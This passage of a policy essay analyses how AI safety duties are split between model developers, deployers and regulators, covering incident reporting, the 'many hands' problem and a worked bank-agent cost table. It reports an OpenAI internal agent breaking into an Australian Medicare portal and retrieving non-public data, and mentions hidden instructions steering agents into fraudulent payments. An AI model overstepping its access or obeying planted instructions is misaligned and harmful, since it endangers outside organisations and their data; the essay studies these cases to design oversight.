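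A form would be enough for the bookshop, because two questions would have revealed the danger: whether the agent reads messages from strangers and whether it can reach private data. A hospital or a bank needs to do more, because it knows things about its patients or customers that whoever wrote the form could not have thought to ask about.

### Drawing a line, or giving everyone the same duty

Cloud companies divide security work mainly according to who controls what. Under Amazon Web Services' shared responsibility model, Amazon secures the buildings, the machines and the software that divides the machines among customers, while each customer secures its own data, accounts and settings. The division also depends on the product. A company that rents a bare server has to install security updates on it, while one that rents a finished email service leaves that to the provider. The same rule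 applied to AI would leave more of the work to a company that downloads an open-weight model than to one that uses a closed model through the developer's service.

This gives both sides a usable checklist, but the party that controls a setting is not always the one that can make it safe most cheaply. In 2019 an intruder exploited a wrongly configured firewall at Capital One, an American bank that used Amazon's cloud, and copied data about roughly 106 million people. The bank was responsible for configuring the firewall. Later that year Amazon added a safeguard that makes this kind of attack harder. It could protect thousands of customers from the same mistake, but only if they switched it on. A developer that leaves an agent's riskier tools off by default offers similar protection, and small customers don't have to do anything to get it.

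The *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, asks every company in the chain to take the same six steps. In the OECD's summary, a company should build responsible conduct into its policies, identify possible harms, prevent or reduce them, track the results, communicate what it has done, and help remedy any harm that occurs. *The OECD's new responsible AI guidance*, an introduction for businesses, addresses companies that invest in AI as well as those that develop or use it.

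Under the OECD's wider guidelines for multinational companies, what a company should do depends on whether it caused a harm, contributed to it, or is only linked to it through a product or business partner. A company that causes or contributes to a harm should stop doing so and help repair it. One that is only linked to the harm should use its influence over the others involved. The bookshop and the developer probably both contributed to the leak, so neither could treat it as solely the other's responsibility. An investor in the developer might only be linked to the leak, but it could still ask whether the developer tests for hidden instructions.

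The OECD's guidance is voluntary, and asking everyone to look for every harm could waste a lot of work. OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* instead criticises it for failing to identify many of the human and environmental risks of AI. The guidance's advantage over a plain test of cost is its last step, remediation. The company that could have prevented the leak most cheaply may have done nothing, and somebody still has to tell 3,000 people that a stranger has their addresses.

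### What has to pass between the parties

All of these divisions depend on the developer telling its customers about the model's known limits, its test results and the conditions for safe use, and telling them when it changes the model. Suppose a clinic employs enough nurses to check 200 doubtful answers a day. The developer releases a version that marks 400 a day as doubtful, and half of them now go unchecked. The new version may be more accurate in the developer's own tests and still make the clinic less safe if nobody there knows about the change.

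Teichmann describes how these facts pass from one document to the next. The developer's model card, a standard description of a model's training, performance and known failures, feeds into the technical file of the company that builds the product. That company then writes instructions for the deployer. A fact left out of one document is usually missing from all the later ones. The EU's duties to cooperate under Article 25(2) will let some companies go back and ask for it.

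Customers have to report incidents, misuse and near misses back up the chain. Logs make this possible. The EU requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, which is long enough to investigate an agent that deletes a file, but perhaps not one that gives bad advice about a pension. Logs also contain personal data, which privacy law requires companies to keep to a minimum. Teichmann suggests replacing names with codes and combining records, and calls for AI and data protection authorities to issue joint guidance.

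Customers have reasons not to report faults, though. A bank that reports a fault helps every competitor that uses the same model, and the report may help someone who sues the bank. A contract can require reports, or the developer can offer a discount in exchange for them. Regulators can make reporting safer by agreeing not to penalise honest mistakes. American aviation has worked this way since 1976. NASA collects confidential reports of near misses from pilots and other staff, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly.

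### Eighty-three days in Australia

Some people who need a warning are outside the chain. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, had no contract with OpenAI. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

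The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models and was assigned to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. Early on 19 June, it got into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing what it described as billions of training and evaluation runs. At 2.42 am Australian time on 10 September, it emailed an inbox that Services Australia uses for security tips from the public.

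Staff found the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

The agent did little direct damage. OpenAI reported no evidence that it had reached patients' records or personal information, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). But the agent had found a flaw that let it make the server carry out instructions without a password, and anyone else who found the flaw could have used it too. Suppose criminals had a 1 percent chance each week of discovering it. The chance that they had found it would have reached about 11 percent by the time OpenAI sent its email, about 12 weeks after the breach. If OpenAI had noticed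 the breach and warned the agency within a week, the chance would have been 1 percent.

A reporting deadline would have removed only part of this delay. OpenAI took up to 54 days to document the breach and at least another 29 to report it. If it had had to report within 15 days of discovery, as California requires for critical safety incidents, the email would have arrived two weeks earlier, and under New York's 72-hour limit it would have arrived 26 days earlier. Neither deadline would have shortened the time OpenAI took to document the breach, because both start at discovery. Such deadlines can even discourage developers from looking for breaches, since a developer that never reviews its agents' runs never discovers anything it has to report. A reporting duty therefore works best with a duty to monitor.

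The delay at the Australian end shows that incident reports and recipients prepared to handle them are complements too. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, but it also found that the government had designed its own procedures for malicious attacks, not for novel incidents like this one. It recommends that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time, including cases where a model misbehaves without breaking into anything.

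OpenAI apologised for the breach and for how it responded in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The government has accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report cyber incidents "rapidly", and a law is due in 2027.

### Incidents that nobody has to report

If the same thing had happened to a European health agency, the EU's AI Act might not have required a report. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An agent that reads some program files and leaves a small test file on a server probably causes none of these.

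The definition covers harm that occurred, not harm that could have occurred. It also refers to AI systems rather than models, although Article 55 uses it for the reports that developers of the most capable models must make. The voluntary Code of Practice goes further and commits developers to report, within five days, a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. A developer could still argue that a breach like the Australian one was not serious. These reports also go to the authorities, so the organisation that needs to repair its server has to learn of the breach some other way.

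Regulators lose most of the evidence if near misses go unreported. Suppose agents exceed their permissions 100 times a year, and one case in 50 does serious harm. A regulator that hears only about serious harm learns of two cases a year, which could easily look like unrelated accidents. If it heard about all 100, it could see which tools and instructions the cases have in common. In a letter to OpenAI, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asks for this kind of number: how often in the past year an internal model acted outside its authorised boundary, and how many of those cases the company disclosed to anyone.

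If developers reported everything to everyone, recipients could miss urgent warnings. Services Australia took more than a day to notice a single email. A sensible rule would require developers to warn an affected organisation immediately, through a contact that someone monitors day and night, and to report near misses to regulators in regular batches.

### When everyone did their part

Even well-informed companies can each do their own job properly and still cause harm together. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in a 1980 work about public officials. Gardhouse and colleagues find the same problem in AI agents.

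Suppose a developer trains its model to ask for approval before it does anything irreversible. A software company builds a payment tool and labels refunds as reversible, because a shop can usually reclaim them. The shop lets its agent give refunds below $50 without approval, because it can afford to lose $50. A fraudster then obtains 400 refunds of $49 each and withdraws the $19,600 before anybody notices. All three companies made a defensible choice, but none was responsible for limiting the total refunded.

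Gardhouse and colleagues argue that requiring providers to disclose information does not solve this. In the example, the shop could have read every document the other two companies wrote and still not asked how many refunds the agent might give in one night.

One remedy is to make a single company responsible for the whole system as well as its own part. This should usually be the company that decides what the system may do. Here that is the shop, because it can set a daily limit. The company should also be able to explain afterwards what happened. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* lists what a company may need to know about a refund: which model ran, what data the agent used, which policy allowed the payment, and who could have stopped it. If nobody can say who could stop a payment before the agent goes into service, there is a gap in the company's risk management.

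This remedy fails when agents from different companies interact, because no one assembled the whole system. The EU's Code of Practice recognises the risks of such interactions, but Gardhouse and Oueslati, in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, point out that it gives no guidance on how to reduce them or whether model developers are responsible for doing so. Where the agents meet on a marketplace, its operator may be best placed to manage these risks. Stock exchanges already suspend trading when prices move too fast, without working out which trader is at fault.

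### A worked example: a bank's customer-service agent

The following example allocation uses invented figures. A bank buys access to a closed general-purpose model and builds an agent that answers customers' questions and makes payments for them. The amounts are in thousands of dollars a year and include harm to the bank's customers and to outsiders. The developer's costs are this bank's share of what the developer spends on all its customers.

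**Wrong information about fees** causes an expected loss of 1,000 if no one takes precautions. The developer can spend 50 to train the model to invent fewer facts, but this prevents only 20 percent of the loss because the training doesn't give the model the bank's fees. The bank can spend 60 to make the agent quote from its current fee list, which prevents 90 percent. The two measures are substitutes. Once the bank has acted, the developer's training would cost 50 and prevent only another 20 in losses, so the bank should act alone.

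Hidden instructions can make a model send payments to fraudsters, with an expected loss of 2,000. The developer can train the model to resist such instructions for 100, which prevents 80 percent of the loss. The bank can limit payments and have staff approve unusual ones for 150, which prevents 85 percent. If the two measures fail independently, using both leaves only 3 percent of the loss. The measures are substitutes, but the loss is large enough to justify paying for both.

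Some customers are deceived into asking the agent for a transfer, such as a pensioner whom a caller persuades to move her savings to a "safe" account. The expected loss from such cases is 800. The developer can train the model to recognise the signs and hand the conversation to a person, which costs 50. The bank can employ people to take over, which costs 200. The training achieves nothing without staff to take over. The staff alone would prevent 20 percent of the loss, because some customers ask for a person themselves. Together, the two measures prevent 70 percent. They are complements, and neither is worth buying without the other.

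**A change to the model.** A new version of the model may follow the bank's instructions less well, at an expected loss of 300. The developer can give notice and keep the old version available for a month, at a cost of 10. The bank can run its own tests for 40. Without notice, it has to test on a fixed schedule, so it catches problems late and prevents half of the loss. With notice, it can test each version before using it and prevent 90 percent of the loss, so these measures are also complements.

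**Help with malicious software.** Someone may use the bank's chat window to get free help writing malicious software, at an expected loss of 500 to the victims. Training the model to refuse would cost the developer 20 and prevent 90 percent of the harm. Restricting the agent to banking questions would cost the bank 10 and block nearly all such requests to the bank, but it would prevent only 10 percent of the harm because most of the people making them would move to another product built on the same model. The developer should act alone.

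The total cost of each risk, counting precautions and remaining losses, is then:

| Risk | Nobody acts | Developer alone | Bank alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fees | 1,000 | 850 | 160 | 190 |
| Hidden instructions | 2,000 | 500 | 450 | 310 |
| Deceived customers | 800 | 850 | 840 | 490 |
| Change to the model | 300 | 310 | 190 | 80 |
| Malicious software | 500 | 70 | 460 | 75 |

If the cheapest option is chosen in every row, the five risks cost 1,110 in total. If only the developer could act, and took just the precautions worth their cost, the total would be 2,520. If only the bank could act, it would be 2,060.

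The bank should lead on four of the five risks, because it knows its fees, its normal payments, its customers and what a good answer looks like. The developer knows more about attacks, since it sees attempts against many customers. The allocation also has to say who checks that each party has done its work:

| Risk | Lead party | Supporting party | Information each needs | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
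| Wrong fees | Bank | None | Bank: current fees and how often the agent misquotes them | Bank's auditors, by sampling answers |
| Hidden instructions | Bank | Developer | Bank: results of attacks on the model. Developer: examples of attempts on the bank | Outside testers who attack the agent; the financial regulator |
| Deceived customers | Bank | Developer | Bank: how often the model misses the signs. Developer: missed cases, with names removed | Financial regulator, from complaints and waiting times |
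| Change to the model | Bank | Developer | Bank: what will change and when. Developer: which of the bank's tests the new version fails | Bank's auditors |
| Malicious software | Developer | Bank, for reports only | Developer: suspicious conversations. Bank: what to report and to whom | A public institute that tests models |

If the bank hired a software company to build the agent, that company would take over some of the bank's tasks, such as connecting the agent to the list of fees. The bank would still have to keep the list correct.

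The allocation can change as models improve. If the developer's training later prevented 97 percent of the losses from hidden instructions at the same price, a loss of 60 would remain. The bank's payment limits would then save 51 and cost 150, so the developer should act alone on that risk too. The two companies should therefore repeat the comparison whenever the model or the agent's permissions change substantially.

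Legal duties may not match the table. In the EU, a customer-service agent is not normally a high-risk system, but it would become one if the bank let it assess who should get a loan. Panai, Feliciano and colleagues note in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) that agent providers face several laws at once, including laws on data protection and the security of digital products. The bank may therefore have to show the same payment controls to more than one authority.

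### Duplicated work, small firms and blame

A common objection to dividing the work is that companies will duplicate each other's efforts. If several banks each tested the same model for the same general weakness, they would all pay for something a single independent tester could find and publish. Companies should be able to rely on each other's evidence, as South Korea's rules allow, and test only what is particular to their own use. But some duplication is worth keeping. In the example, the bank and the developer both guard against hidden instructions, and cutting either precaution would raise the total cost.

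Small firms have a stronger complaint, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A $50,000 review costs a company with ten employees $5,000 per person and a company with 10,000 employees $5 per person. Teichmann points out that the EU's AI Act assigns duties by role but allows simpler compliance for smaller providers. Simply exempting small firms would not reduce the risk, since a four-person shop can leak as many addresses as a large one. It is better to move the work to a developer or software company that can do it cheaply for all the small firms, by shipping an agent with safe settings and a short form. A small firm then needs to do more only if it changes the settings.

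The last objection is that when several companies share a task, each can blame the others. This danger is real if a contract or law only makes everyone responsible, but smaller if the contract or law names a lead for each risk and lists what the others owe the lead. If a fraudster empties an account through the bank's AI agent, the bank has to compensate the customer and explain what happened. It can then recover part of the loss if the developer overstated how well the model resists hidden instructions, and an indemnity can set the amount in advance. The developer's published test results and the bank's logs would provide the evidence.

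Naming a lead may cause the supporting party to do less. A developer that knows the bank will compensate every customer has less reason to keep improving its model, unless the bank can switch to a competitor's model or make the developer pay. A bank that depends on one model and would need a year to replace it has little power to do either. In such cases, a regulator may have to enforce the developer's share of the work.
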